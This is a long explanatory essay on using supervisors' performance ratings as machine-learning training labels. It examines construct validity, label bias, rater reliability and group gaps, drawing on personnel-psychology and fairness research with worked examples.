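# Performance ratings as training labels: construct validity and inherited bias

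## What a rating is supposed to measure, and what a model learns from it

Organisations hold many records in which one person has scored another, such as supervisors' annual reviews, admissions readers' marks and interviewers' grades. Developers of machine learning models often use these scores as training data. A model trained on thousands of past cases and their scores predicts the score a new person would get. The organisation usually wants to know something else, such as who will do the job well, which nobody can measure directly. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give the usual reason for using past evaluations instead: success in a job is ambiguous, and employers typically observe it only in the people they hired.

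Suppose a firm wants to rank applicants for a customer support job and has records on 5,000 people who have done the job. Each record contains an application file (education, past jobs, an aptitude test score, a cover letter) and a rating from 1 to 5 that a supervisor gave after the person's first year. In supervised learning, the file supplies the inputs and the rating is the label, the recorded answer that the model should predict. Training searches for a rule that turns files into numbers close to the recorded ratings. With a typical method, the resulting rule gives roughly the average rating that past employees with similar files received.

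Nobody tells the software which details in the file matter, or whether the ratings were any good. Barocas and Selbst (2015) made this point to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. If an employer has marked down disabled workers who perform as well as their colleagues, a computer cannot detect this, and it "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth".

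Before training, the firm's developers set aside some of the records, say 1,000. Afterwards, they run the rule on those records and compare its predictions with the supervisors' ratings. This guards against a rule that has merely memorised its examples. If the predictions track the ratings, the rule works on people it wasn't trained on, at least those like the people in the records.

### The quality and its stand-in

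Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the unobserved quality that decision makers care about and Y for the recorded stand-in that the model predicts. One of their examples is supervisor reviews used in place of job performance. So in the firm's case, Y* is job performance (the target construct) and Y is the rating (a proxy label).

They also split the building of a model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how to approximate Y* from the records they have. In the prediction step, the software learns to predict that approximation from the inputs. The firm probably didn't notice that it had taken a measurement step, because it used the rating as it stood. Doing so assumes that Y equals Y*. Researchers make this assumption too. Guerdan and colleagues found five papers that rely on it when they classified published methods for combining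 human and machine judgment.

Social scientists treat the soundness of this assumption as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea into research on algorithmic fairness. They argue that many of the harms discussed in that research come from a mismatch between a construct and the number used to measure it, and that computer scientists tend to overlook this mismatch because they treat the two as the same.

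Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as always a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence. For a supervisor's rating, the relevant questions are whether it covers the whole job, whether it agrees with other good measures of performance, whether it varies with things unrelated to performance, and what happens to people when the firm acts on it. The rating should also be reliable, so that the same work gets about the same score twice. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score, computed from students' test results, went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. It is hard to believe that the teaching changed that much. They also cite a fifth-grade teacher who got a low score from a similar model despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents. In her case, human judgment was the evidence against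 the score. A supervisor's rating is itself a human judgment, so the firm needs other kinds of evidence to check it.

Even before Y is compared with Y*, people may disagree about what Y* is. One manager may use "good performance" to mean speed, while another uses it to mean patience with angry customers. Jacobs and Wallach think a contested construct can still be measured, but they want whoever measures it to state which understanding they are using. Otherwise, the distance between Y and Y* is undefined. A firm that wanted to know only whom its supervisors would rate highly could set Y* equal to Y and be right by definition, but few firms would describe their aim that way.

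### Contamination and deficiency

Personnel psychologists worried about this long before anyone trained a model on ratings. They check a selection test against some measure of later performance, called the criterion, so the check is only as good as the criterion. In 1949, Robert Thorndike used the phrase "ultimate criterion" for the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. Any measure an employer can collect only approximates it. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how to measure job performance in the US military, identifies two ways the approximation fails.

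One problem with ratings is contamination, where things irrelevant to the target construct affect the score. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decision making after learning that the employee got a top score on a critical reasoning test. Knowing the test score may affect the rating as much as the employee's ability does, or more.

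This would be a particular problem for the firm, because an aptitude score is among its model's inputs. If supervisors had seen the scores and let them influence their ratings, aptitude scores would predict ratings, even in the held-out records. The contamination would make the model look more accurate. The National Research Council warned of the same problem for ordinary selection tests, where contamination does the most harm when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictors. Its examples of irrelevant influences on a rating include race, gender and personal appearance, and application files contain traces of all three.

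The other failure is deficiency, where the score leaves out part of the target construct. Military training grades came largely from written tests, so they could miss whether a recruit could handle the equipment. In the customer support firm, a supervisor might see call times and complaints but never see who teaches the new starters. The resulting ratings would not train the software to give weight to information in a file that predicts good teaching. The damage again depends on the inputs, because if nothing in the files relates to teaching, even perfect ratings could not train the model to identify good teachers.

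### Random error, label bias and true differences

Some errors in a rating are random rather than biased. Jacobs and Wallach explain the difference with height. If you measure someone many times with a ruler, each reading is the true height plus a small error. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average approaches the true height as you take more readings. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles won't help, because the errors are all in the same direction, and comparing average heights for men and women would exaggerate the real difference.

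Ratings can contain both kinds of error, and it helps to say where each comes from. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model human labels as a true value plus three components. Their subject is annotators who label training data, but the scheme carries over to supervisors easily enough:

rating = true value + difficulty of the case + tendency of the rater + noise of the occasion

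The first error component covers whatever makes a case hard for everyone to rate, such as an employee working night shifts that no supervisor sees. The rater's tendency is a stable habit, like leniency, and is one source of what psychologists call rater effects. The occasion component covers tiredness and distraction. Averaging over many raters and occasions shrinks the last two components, but not an error that all the raters share. If every supervisor in the firm slightly undervalues the work of older employees, an average of ten supervisors will too. Harshness towards only some employees doesn't fit neatly into any of the three components, because it depends on both the rater and the person rated.

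Label bias is a systematic gap between label and target construct that differs between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define it formally. For two groups A and B, a label is biased if

P(Y = Y* | A) ≠ P(Y = Y* | B)

That is, the label matches the truth more often in one group than in the other. The formula suits yes-or-no labels better than it suits ratings. Supervisors could overrate a fifth of the men and underrate a fifth of the women, and the match rates would be equal. For a five-point scale it is more useful to compare the average error, Y − Y*, in each group. The gap that the firm can see in its records then has two parts:

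gap in average rating = gap in average performance + gap in average error

Suppose men's ratings average 0.3 points higher than women's. The men may have performed 0.3 points better and been rated fairly, both groups may have performed equally, making the whole gap label bias, or the women may have performed 0.2 points better, making the bias 0.5. The records fit all three cases equally well. Equal average ratings wouldn't prove the ratings fair either, since bias could be hiding a true difference. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that data alone cannot establish label bias, because their definition of it refers to Y*, which isn't in the data.

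A true difference in this sense need not be innate or fair. If the firm gives women worse shifts and less training, their performance may suffer, and a rating that records this accurately has no label bias. The firm is still treating women unfairly, but better ratings won't fix that.

### How a label comes to miss its target

Li and colleagues describe three ways a label can become biased. First, it may measure a different construct from the one that matters, as when a developer uses income as a proxy for skill. Second, the construct may be right, but the instrument may work less well for some people. Their example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, which missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Third, the label may be a human judgment that systematically disfavours a group. These problems can overlap.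 Promotions, for example, are a poor measure of skill and also depend on managers' judgments, which may be biased.

These problems arise even for people who have a label. Most applicants to the firm never got one because the firm turned them down, a problem Guerdan and colleagues call selective labels. It is one of their five sources of target variable bias. Of the five, only measurement error in the label can arise when the decision has no influence on the outcome. Hiring does influence the outcome, so the firm faces all five.

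Suppose the firm used to accept applicants with weak degrees only if they were brilliant at interview, and those people then got good ratings. The files record the degree but not the interview, so a model trained on the files learns that a weak degree does no harm, and it will recommend applicants who have weak degrees and are not brilliant. This example involves both selection bias (past decisions determined who has a rating) and confounding (something missing from the files affected both the hiring decision and later performance). The remaining source of bias in the framework is the effect of the decision itself. If the firm gave its favourite recruits the best mentors, some of their later success is due to the mentors.

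Selection also leaves some groups with few records. Barocas and Selbst describe a firm with a few older employees who excel at a job without the credentials that most of their successful colleagues have. Software trained on such records is unlikely to learn what makes the older employees valuable, even if every rating is accurate.

Developers sometimes catch this. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. One had built a model to flag patients at risk of celiac disease. It predicted test results well, but the patients who had been tested already looked ill to their doctors, and the clinic wanted to screen everyone who came in. The team couldn't find a way round this and dropped the project.

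### What the accuracy test leaves out

The firm's developers will want to know how far their predictions are from actual job performance. That distance has two parts:

prediction − Y* = (prediction − Y) + (Y − Y*)

The test on held-out records measures the first bracket but not the second, because those records contain Y and not Y*. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that strong results on held-out data are not enough to show that a model makes valid predictions of the target. Worse, if supervisors mark women down and gender can be inferred from the files, a model that reproduces the markdown will score better on the held-out ratings than one that leaves it out.

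Tests against Y and tests against Y* can even give opposite results. Li and colleagues showed this using US census records from 1994, in which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earned over $50,000. They treated high income as a faulty proxy for some other quality, such as contribution to the economy, and simulated that quality by changing enough women's labels from "no" to "yes" to match the men's rate. Then they trained models on the original income labels, adding up to 200 records one at a time with a method designed to reduce gaps between groups. The models predicted the income labels more accurately for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as records were added. But they predicted the simulated quality less accurately for women, and that gap widened.

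This probably happens because a model that predicts "no" for nearly every woman usually matches the income labels but is wrong about all the women whom the researchers switched. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal in 1,471 tweets labelled for offensive language, where they deliberately took each tweet's label from the annotator with the largest bias against African American English. Both set-ups partly build in this result, one through an invented Y* and the other through a worst-case choice of labels, so they show that the reversal can happen but not how often it does.

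In practice, developers tend to be stricter about predictive performance, which they can measure, than about validity. Several of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had hard cutoffs for predictive performance. One would go ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They relaxed their standards for validity when the stakes seemed low or better data would have cost too much. Predictability could also influence which label they chose. One interviewee, working on complications of diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict and switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the available inputs. Some interviewees did examine their labels. A developer of essay-scoring software printed out student essays, handed them to colleagues who had been teachers, and asked them why a grader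 had given each score.

The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, considers what problems would remain if a model predicted the proxy perfectly. For the firm, such a model would predict exactly what rating each applicant would get from a supervisor after a year. It would pass any test on held-out ratings, but it would also reproduce every supervisor's leniency, blind spots and prejudices. To find them, the firm would need evidence about performance that didn't come from the ratings.

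## How much of a rating reflects the person rated

Comparing several people's ratings of the same employee can reveal some faults in the ratings without outside evidence. If two supervisors give Ana different scores for the same year, the difference must have something to do with the supervisors, since both are rating the same person.

Psychologists suspected early on that ratings depend heavily on the rater. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, report figures that the psychologist Edward Thorndike published in 1920. One judge had rated 137 aviation cadets on several qualities. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the judge's scores for intelligence correlated .64 with those for character, .58 with leadership and .51 with physique. So strong a link between intelligence and physique is hard to believe. When eight judges rated the men,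 general ability as an officer correlated .67 on average with flying ability, a very specialised skill. Thorndike concluded that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities".

This tendency is called the halo effect, in which a rater's general attitude towards someone affects the scores for each ability. But scores for different abilities could also be correlated because the abilities themselves are. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, point out that traits like conscientiousness help with many parts of a job. Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, likewise conclude that one rater's halo cannot alone explain why scores on different parts of a job are correlated. With only one rater, nobody can tell whether a cadet's scores are all high because of a halo effect or because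 the cadet is good all round. A second rater helps, because the first rater's private impression shouldn't affect the second rater's scores.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose two supervisors at the customer support firm each rate Ana and Ben:

| | Supervisor X | Supervisor Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Suppose rater X gives Ana 5 and Ben 3, and rater Y gives them both 3. Ana averages a point more than Ben, which is the effect of the ratee (the person rated). X averages a point more than Y, which is the effect of leniency. If these were the only effects, X would have given Ana 4.5 and Ben 3.5. X actually gave 5 and 3, so X thinks better of Ana in particular than leniency explains. Statisticians call this a ratee-by-rater interaction. The variance of the four scores (their average squared distance from the mean of 3.5)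 is 0.75, and each of the three effects contributes 0.25. The person rated therefore accounts for a third of the variation in this example.

Real studies use more people, and forms with several questions on each of several performance dimensions, such as teamwork or communication. This lets researchers estimate two more parts:

variance of ratings = general ratee effect + dimension effects + rater-related effects + residual error

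The general effect is what all the raters agree on about a person across every dimension. A dimension effect is their agreement that someone is better at, say, teamwork than at the rest of the job. Rater-related effects include leniency and the interaction. Halo is also a rater-related effect, because it makes one rater's scores for a person move together without affecting other raters' scores. The rest is residual error.

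*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) applied this kind of analysis to two sets of managers, one of 2,350 and one of 2,142. Two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager all rated the manager's work on three dimensions, for staff development. The manager's performance, overall and on the specific dimensions, explained 21% of the variance in ratings in the first set and 25% in the second. The raters' idiosyncratic tendencies explained at least twice as much, 62% and 53%, and random error explained 11% and 18%. Most of the small remainder came from the rater's position in the organisation.

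The split is less certain than those percentages suggest. In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues note that the statistical method Scullen and colleagues chose has given misleading results in similar problems. Across the studies they reviewed, the general effect ranged from 3.5% to 24% and the ratee-by-rater effect from 25% to 62%. They attribute much of this variation to studies that left out one of the components, because its variance then gets counted under another. For example, if only one boss rates each manager, researchers can't separate that boss's quirks from an outlook that bosses share.

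The same team, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, later reanalyzed supervisors' ratings alone in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. They used ratings of 392 managers by 244 supervisors at a British manufacturer, and of 342 managers by 397 supervisors at a range of British firms. Each manager had ratings from about two supervisors. The general effect explained more than 27% of the variance, rater-related effects more than 49%, and dimension effects between 1% and 11%. At the manufacturer, the general effect explained 29% of the variance in one supervisor's score on one dimension, but 50% of the variance in scores averaged over questions, dimensions and supervisors.

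In the manufacturer's ratings, supervisors' leniency explained 17–22% of the variance, while the ratee-by-rater interaction, meaning a supervisor's particular opinion of an individual employee, explained 26–34%. An employer can partly correct for leniency by subtracting each supervisor's average score, if it assumes that all supervisors have equally good staff, but this doesn't correct for the interaction.

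Because the dimension effects are small, a "teamwork" model and a "customer focus" model trained on separate boxes of an appraisal form would probably learn much the same thing. Jackson and colleagues suggest that busy managers may give similar scores on every dimension, or that the dimensions don't match what supervisors can judge. Everyone rated in these two samples was a manager, so the split for call-centre staff could well be different.

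### How closely two supervisors agree

Interrater reliability is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same people. If the raters are interchangeable, it is also the share of the variance that they have in common. For more than 25 years, the usual figure for supervisors was .52, from a 1996 analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt that pooled 40 studies of overall job performance. Some psychologists took it to mean that about half of the variance in ratings is measurement error. Shen (2014) defended the estimate itself as robust.

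Two newer analyses found a higher figure. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argued that earlier work had often compared unlike raters, such as a direct supervisor and a more senior leader who saw less of the employee. Across 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee, they found an average reliability of .65. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, also found an average of .65 across 132 samples, using a weighting method that keeps a few large studies from dominating the result. But they advise against using a single average, because reliability was .57 for managers and .68 for everyone else.

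The reliability of a rating depends on the reason for it as well as on the job. Speer and colleagues found a reliability of .67 for ratings that supervisors gave for research and .60 for those they gave in the ordinary running of an organisation. Developers mostly train models on the ordinary kind, so .60 is probably the better estimate for the customer support firm.

Even .52 seems high next to the 21–25% that Scullen and colleagues attributed to the ratee, partly because the figures measure different things. Scullen and colleagues credited the ratee only with what bosses, peers and subordinates all saw alike. Two supervisors also share a supervisor's view of the job, which raises their agreement. Hoffman and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which ratings from raters at the same level correlated .40 on average, and ratings from raters at different levels only .22.

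### Noise, outside influences and deliberate distortion

A reliability figure shows how much ratings disagree but not why. *Explaining the Weak Relationship Between Job Performance and Ratings of Job Performance* (Murphy, 2008) describes three models of how ratings come to differ from performance, each of which implies a different remedy.

In the one-factor model, a rating is performance plus measurement error. The remedy is a formula called the correction for attenuation, which estimates how well a test would predict ratings that contained no such error:

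corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings)

If an aptitude test correlates .25 with ratings, the corrected correlation is .35 with a reliability of .52 and .31 with a reliability of .65. Psychologists argue so much over the right reliability figure partly because a lower one makes their tests look better. The correction does not change the individual ratings, so it gives a developer no better labels to train on.

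In multifactor models, systematic influences other than performance also affect ratings, and the remedy is to find and weaken them. Jackson and colleagues mention what a supervisor happens to remember and how the supervisor uses the rating scale. The National Research Council warned of this contamination.

In mediated models, supervisors may know how someone has performed but record a different rating. A supervisor might inflate a score to avoid an argument or to get a team member a pay rise. Teaching supervisors to observe more carefully wouldn't help much with this. Murphy's remedy is to give raters the tools and incentive to be accurate, and to remove the penalties for honesty. A firm can't do that retrospectively for 5,000 old records. A model trained on those scores could still rank people properly if supervisors inflated everyone's score by the same amount, but if they inflated the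 scores of people who tend to complain, the model could learn to favour applicants who resemble complainers.

### Whether disagreement is error

The figure of .52 (or .65) rests on the assumption that everything two raters don't share is error. Murphy and DeShon objected in 2000 that there was "no clear justification" for this. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied the same year that the disagreement comes from leniency, halo, passing moods and random slips. Jackson and colleagues illustrate Murphy and DeShon's objection with two supervisors, one who sees an employee dealing with clients and one who sees the same employee managing logistics. The employee may really be better at one task than the other, so both supervisors may be right.

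Lance (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, similarly argues that raters at different levels (bosses, peers and subordinates) offer alternative and perhaps equally valid views of a person's work. Lance argues that researchers came to treat the differences as bias because they borrowed a statistical framework designed for a different purpose, comparing methods of measuring the same trait. That framework treats differences between methods as a nuisance.

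Some evidence suggests that raters disagree partly because they see different things. Jackson and colleagues cite provisional reliabilities of around .80 from occupations in which two raters watch the same person at the same time in the same setting. But even trained assessors whose only task is rating make well-known errors, so busy supervisors probably make some too.

Jackson and colleagues looked for a reasonable middle position by borrowing a figure from assessment centres, where candidates do several work-like exercises in front of trained assessors. In two earlier studies, between 34% and 38% of the variance in assessment centre scores reflected real differences in how candidates performed across exercises. When the researchers treated the same share of systematic rater variance as valid, reliability rose from .50 to as much as .69 at the manufacturer and from .49 to .66 in the other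 sample. Both results are still below the usual standards. The researchers acknowledge that the borrowed share is a guess, because assessment centres deliberately set exercises that differ.

Shen responds to the viewpoint argument that .52 remains the relevant estimate even if two raters reliably assess different aspects of someone's work. This seems right for training labels. Suppose Ana's supervisor sees only her work with clients and judges it perfectly. The rating is accurate about that part of her job but deficient as a measure of the whole. An applicant's file also doesn't show which supervisor the applicant will get or what that supervisor will see, so the model can't learn from the file to predict the part of a rating that depends on the supervisor, whether that part is error or insight.

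### The share a selection test can predict

Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) built an argument on that last point in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*. Applicants usually take selection tests before they meet the people who will rate them, so the tests shouldn't be able to predict anything about those raters. Foster and colleagues therefore want to judge tests only against the ratee's share of the variance in ratings, which they put at roughly 25%. A test that correlates .20 with ratings explains 4% of their total variance (.20 squared), which is 16% of the ratee's share.

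Foster and colleagues then combined published correlations for an interview, a test of mental ability, a measure of emotional intelligence and a personality questionnaire. Together, these four measures explained 16.4% of the variance in ratings, or about 66% of the share attributable to the person rated. They conclude that a couple of hours of testing already captures most of what anyone could predict about an applicant, and that new tests can do little better.

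Several replies appeared alongside the article. Cucina (2024) objected that the table of correlations behind the 66% was inaccurate. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* describes the method as squaring a correlation and multiplying by 4, and defends the ordinary coefficient. Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, say the argument depends mainly on its premise that only the ratee's share is predictable. If the tests also predict some of the remaining 75%, dividing by 25% gives them too much credit. Ozkum, in *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do*, found in a simulation that the method greatly overestimated the tests' predictive power.

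Foster and colleagues themselves mention a case where the premise fails. When managers interview applicants and later rate the ones they hire, the interview scores can reflect the manager's tastes as well as predict the applicant's performance. At the customer support firm, a supervisor who likes chatty people may score them well at interview and again a year later. If the application files included interview scores, the firm's model would learn this preference and look more accurate as a result.

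A ceiling is still useful to the firm, even if 25% is the wrong figure. With a reliability of .60, a model that perfectly predicted everything supervisors agree on would explain only 60% of the variance in held-out ratings, which is a correlation of about .77. A lower correlation could result from problems with the model or the files, while a higher one would suggest that the files contain clues about who did the rating, such as the office where the employee worked.

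Wang, Myeong and Oswald raise a more basic objection in *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart*. They think employers should improve the ratings, by analysing what the job requires and training raters to a common standard, before anyone calculates what share of the ratings a test predicts. The ratee's share also doesn't reflect performance alone. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that if supervisors have the same bias against a group, it increases both the ratee's share and interrater reliability.

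### Averaging raters

Foster and colleagues recommend collecting several ratings per person wherever possible. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a starting value of .65, the formula gives 1.30/1.65, or about .79, for two raters and 2.60/2.95, or about .88, for four. It works because averaging preserves the variance the raters share but cuts the variance unique to each one to a half with two raters and a quarter with four. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a human rater at $37 to $110 an hour, so they suggest that employers weigh this gain against the expense. They also say averaging works well only if what raters share is relevant to the job and what is unique to each is random error.

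A shared prejudice breaks the condition about relevance. Suppose the firm's ratings have a standard deviation of one point and a reliability of .65. Half of the employees are over 50, both age groups perform equally well, and every supervisor marks the older group down by 0.4 points. Averaging then has this effect:

| Supervisors averaged | Reliability | Markdown in points | Markdown in standard deviations |
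|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .65 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | .79 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| 4 | .88 | 0.4 | 0.47 |

Averaging removes some of the noise in the scores, so the markdown stays the same in points but becomes larger relative to the spread of the averaged scores.

The prejudice also raises the reliability figure. A constant gap of 0.4 points between two groups of equal size adds 0.04 to the variance, all of which the supervisors share. Without the prejudice, they would share 0.61 out of 0.96, and the reliability would be about .64 instead of .65. A variance analysis would attribute the extra 0.04 to the ratees, because all the supervisors give the older employees lower scores.

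Supervisors needn't be equally prejudiced for this to happen. If half of them marked older employees down by 0.8 points and the other half not at all, the average markdown would be 0.4. The supervisors' departures from that average would show up as disagreement, which a firm could investigate, but the average markdown would count as agreement.

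## Comparing ratings with other records of performance

A prejudice that all supervisors share won't show up as disagreement between their ratings, so finding it takes evidence about the work that didn't come from supervisors. Personnel files often contain such evidence, such as sales figures, output counts or absences. Researchers have also tested workers on tasks from the job and tracked how they did later.

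### Ratings and output

Bommer, Johnson and colleagues (1995), in *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance*, pooled studies that had both objective and subjective measures for the same employees. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between the two was .39. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people in the top half on one would be in the top half on the other, compared with 50% by chance.

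Some of the comparisons behind that average paired measures that were unlikely to agree, since a rating of overall performance covers more than sales. Bommer and colleagues found much closer agreement when both measures covered the same aspect of the work. Heneman's meta-analysis of 23 studies found that ratings matched results better when supervisors compared employees with one another than when they scored each person on an absolute scale. Composites of several ratings also matched results better than a single overall judgment. The customer support firm uses the weaker format in both respects, because its supervisors give each person one overall score on an absolute scale from 1 to 5.

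Ratings can also reflect things that output measures don't. Moser, Ebner and colleagues, in *Self‐monitoring and job performance*, combined 35 samples on self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to suit the people around. It correlated .12 with job performance overall, but the link appeared only in supervisors' ratings and not in measures of outcomes. They suspect that self-monitors mostly manage their supervisors' impressions. But self-monitors may really be better colleagues, which sales figures wouldn't show. The link appeared only in ratings of contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, and not in ratings of core tasks.

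A mismatch between ratings and output doesn't show which is wrong. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, notes that critics have long faulted production and sales records as well as ratings. Output records cover only part of the job and depend on conditions outside the worker's control. For example, a mediocre salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a good one with a poor territory.

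### The US military's hands-on tests

In the 1980s the US armed services tried to measure job performance more directly by having personnel carry out tasks from their jobs and scoring how well they did. According to the National Research Council, twelve basic duties, such as land navigation and first aid, made up 60% of the score on the test for Marine riflemen. Live rifle fire made up 25%, and advanced versions of two of the basic duties made up the rest.

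The services then compared these scores with cheaper measures of the same people:

| Measure | Jobs | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about how to do the tasks | 3 Air Force | .54 to .81 |
| Written test of job knowledge | 9 Army | .35 to .57 |
| Job-specific ratings | 9 Army | .18 to .28 |
| Supervisors' ratings | 6 Navy and Air Force | .15 to .37 |
| Peers' ratings | 6 Navy and Air Force | .09 to .45 |

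In all nine Army jobs, the written test tracked hands-on performance better than the ratings did. Random error explains part of the ratings' poor showing, but probably not most of it. Suppose the ratings had a reliability of .60 and the hands-on scores .72, the figure for one of the Navy jobs. Correcting for error in both measures would raise the highest Army correlation from .28 to only about .43:

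.28 / √(.60 × .72) ≈ .43

The Council concluded that ratings were probably not the best available substitute for a hands-on test. It also thought ratings might capture effort, leadership and personal discipline, which the hands-on tests left out. This seems plausible, because supervisors see what soldiers do throughout the year, whereas a test measures what they can do on one day with an examiner watching.

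The hands-on tests had faults of their own. When Marines repeated a task, their two sets of scores correlated .73 for land navigation but only .20 for one of the machine gun tasks. Someone also had to decide how much each task should count. Land navigation correlated .51 with a general aptitude score and live rifle fire only .13, so giving more weight to navigation would make the aptitude test look like a better predictor of performance. The choice of weights depends on what the Marines want from a rifleman, which can't be determined from correlations.

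### Gaps between groups depend on the measure

Across 21 sets of results from the military project, Black personnel scored an average of 0.85 standard deviations below nonminority personnel on a written aptitude test, 0.78 below on the written test of job knowledge, and 0.36 below on the hands-on test. A model trained to predict the written job test would have learned from labels with about twice the gap found in the hands-on scores. The Council suspected that the format was largely responsible, because both written tests were multiple choice. However, the hands-on average is rough. Gaps in individual jobs ranged from a slight Black advantage to a disadvantage of more than a full standard deviation, and a third of the jobs had hands-on data on fewer than 25 minority recruits.

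The gap in ratings is closer to the gap on hands-on measures. The Council cites a review of civilian jobs in which Black and white workers differed by one standard deviation on an aptitude test but by a third of one on measures of performance, which were mostly supervisors' ratings. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) found an average gap of 0.27 standard deviations across many kinds of performance measure, with larger gaps on measures that demanded more reasoning or knowledge.

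A better comparison uses objective and subjective measures of the same workers. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* covers 53 samples in which the same Black and white employees had at least one measure of each kind. The average gap between Black and white employees was nearly identical on the two kinds of measure. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic Group Differences in Measures of Job Performance*, likewise found that gaps in objective measures of work quality, work quantity and absence were as large as those in ratings, or somewhat larger.

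This is the best evidence in personnel records that ratings contain little racial bias on average. If supervisors routinely marked Black employees down heavily, the racial gap should be larger in ratings than in output counts.

It doesn't rule out a smaller markdown, partly because random error shrinks any gap expressed in standard deviations. If two groups' performance really differed by 0.40 standard deviations, fair ratings with a reliability of .60 would show a gap of about 0.31 (0.40 × √.60). If ratings with that reliability showed the full 0.40, some of it would be bias, even though it matched the true gap. Raters' opposite biases can also offset each other in an average. The Council quotes a 1983 review that found raters tended to favour people of their own race, possibly depending on how integrated the workplace was.

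The choice of performance measure also affected whether the military aptitude test seemed to favor women or men. When analysts fitted one prediction formula to both sexes together, it tended to overestimate women's hands-on scores in eight of the twelve jobs where they could make the comparison. The formula seemed to underestimate women's scores on the written job test in five of seven jobs. These samples were also small, but an audit for bias against women could have reached either conclusion, depending on which score it used as the label.

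### Performance and potential at a retail chain

*“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) found a similar split within a single appraisal form. The study covered 29,809 management-track employees, 41% of them women, at a large North American retail chain from 2011 to 2015. Each year, supervisors gave every subordinate separate scores from 1 to 3 for performance, meaning past achievements in the current role, and potential, meaning what the person might contribute in future.

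Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top score for performance and 21% less likely to get the bottom one. For potential, they were 28% less likely to get the top score and 12% more likely to get the bottom one. Some of these percentages compare small groups, since only about 5% of men got the top score for potential. On average, women scored about 0.03 points higher than men on performance and 0.08 lower on potential.

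The gender gap in potential scores mattered more for promotion. Moving from the middle to the top potential score was associated with a rise of 9.0 percentage points in the annual promotion rate, compared with 3.2 points for the same move in performance score. Each year the chain promoted 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women. Differences in potential scores accounted for about half of this gap in promotion rates, and a third of the gap that remained after controlling for performance scores, demographics and location. *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025) gives a detailed breakdown. Among employees with the top performance score and the bottom potential score, the chain promoted 8% of men and 6% of women a year. Among those with a middle performance score and the top potential score, it promoted 21% of men and 25% of women.

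Women got higher performance ratings the next year than men who had started with the same performance and potential scores, by about 0.03 points. If the potential scores were accurate forecasts, the two groups should have done equally well. The difference also appeared among newly promoted employees, whose next ratings were for a new job. Yet the women's next potential scores were again lower than those of comparable men, by about 0.05 points.

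A gap of 0.03 points is small, and noise could account for some of it. If women at the chain perform slightly better on average, a woman with a 2 is more likely than a man with a 2 to have scored low by chance, and her next score will tend to be higher. But noise of this kind gives managers no reason to score women lower on potential.

The larger difficulty is that the later results are also supervisors' ratings. Managers may have rated women's performance generously to raise morale or make up for the low potential scores. Benson and colleagues doubt it, because the chain didn't show employees their ratings, and a high performance score raised women's chances of promotion about as much as men's. They also had sales figures for 1,062 workers who were rated at some point. The women sold roughly 10% more per hour than the men, relative to targets that the chain set by location, month and shift.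 They also had higher performance ratings and lower potential ratings. The targets correct for much of the usual problem of unequal territories. But most of the sales and ratings came from different months, and only 241 monthly records had both, too few to estimate the gap in potential ratings precisely.

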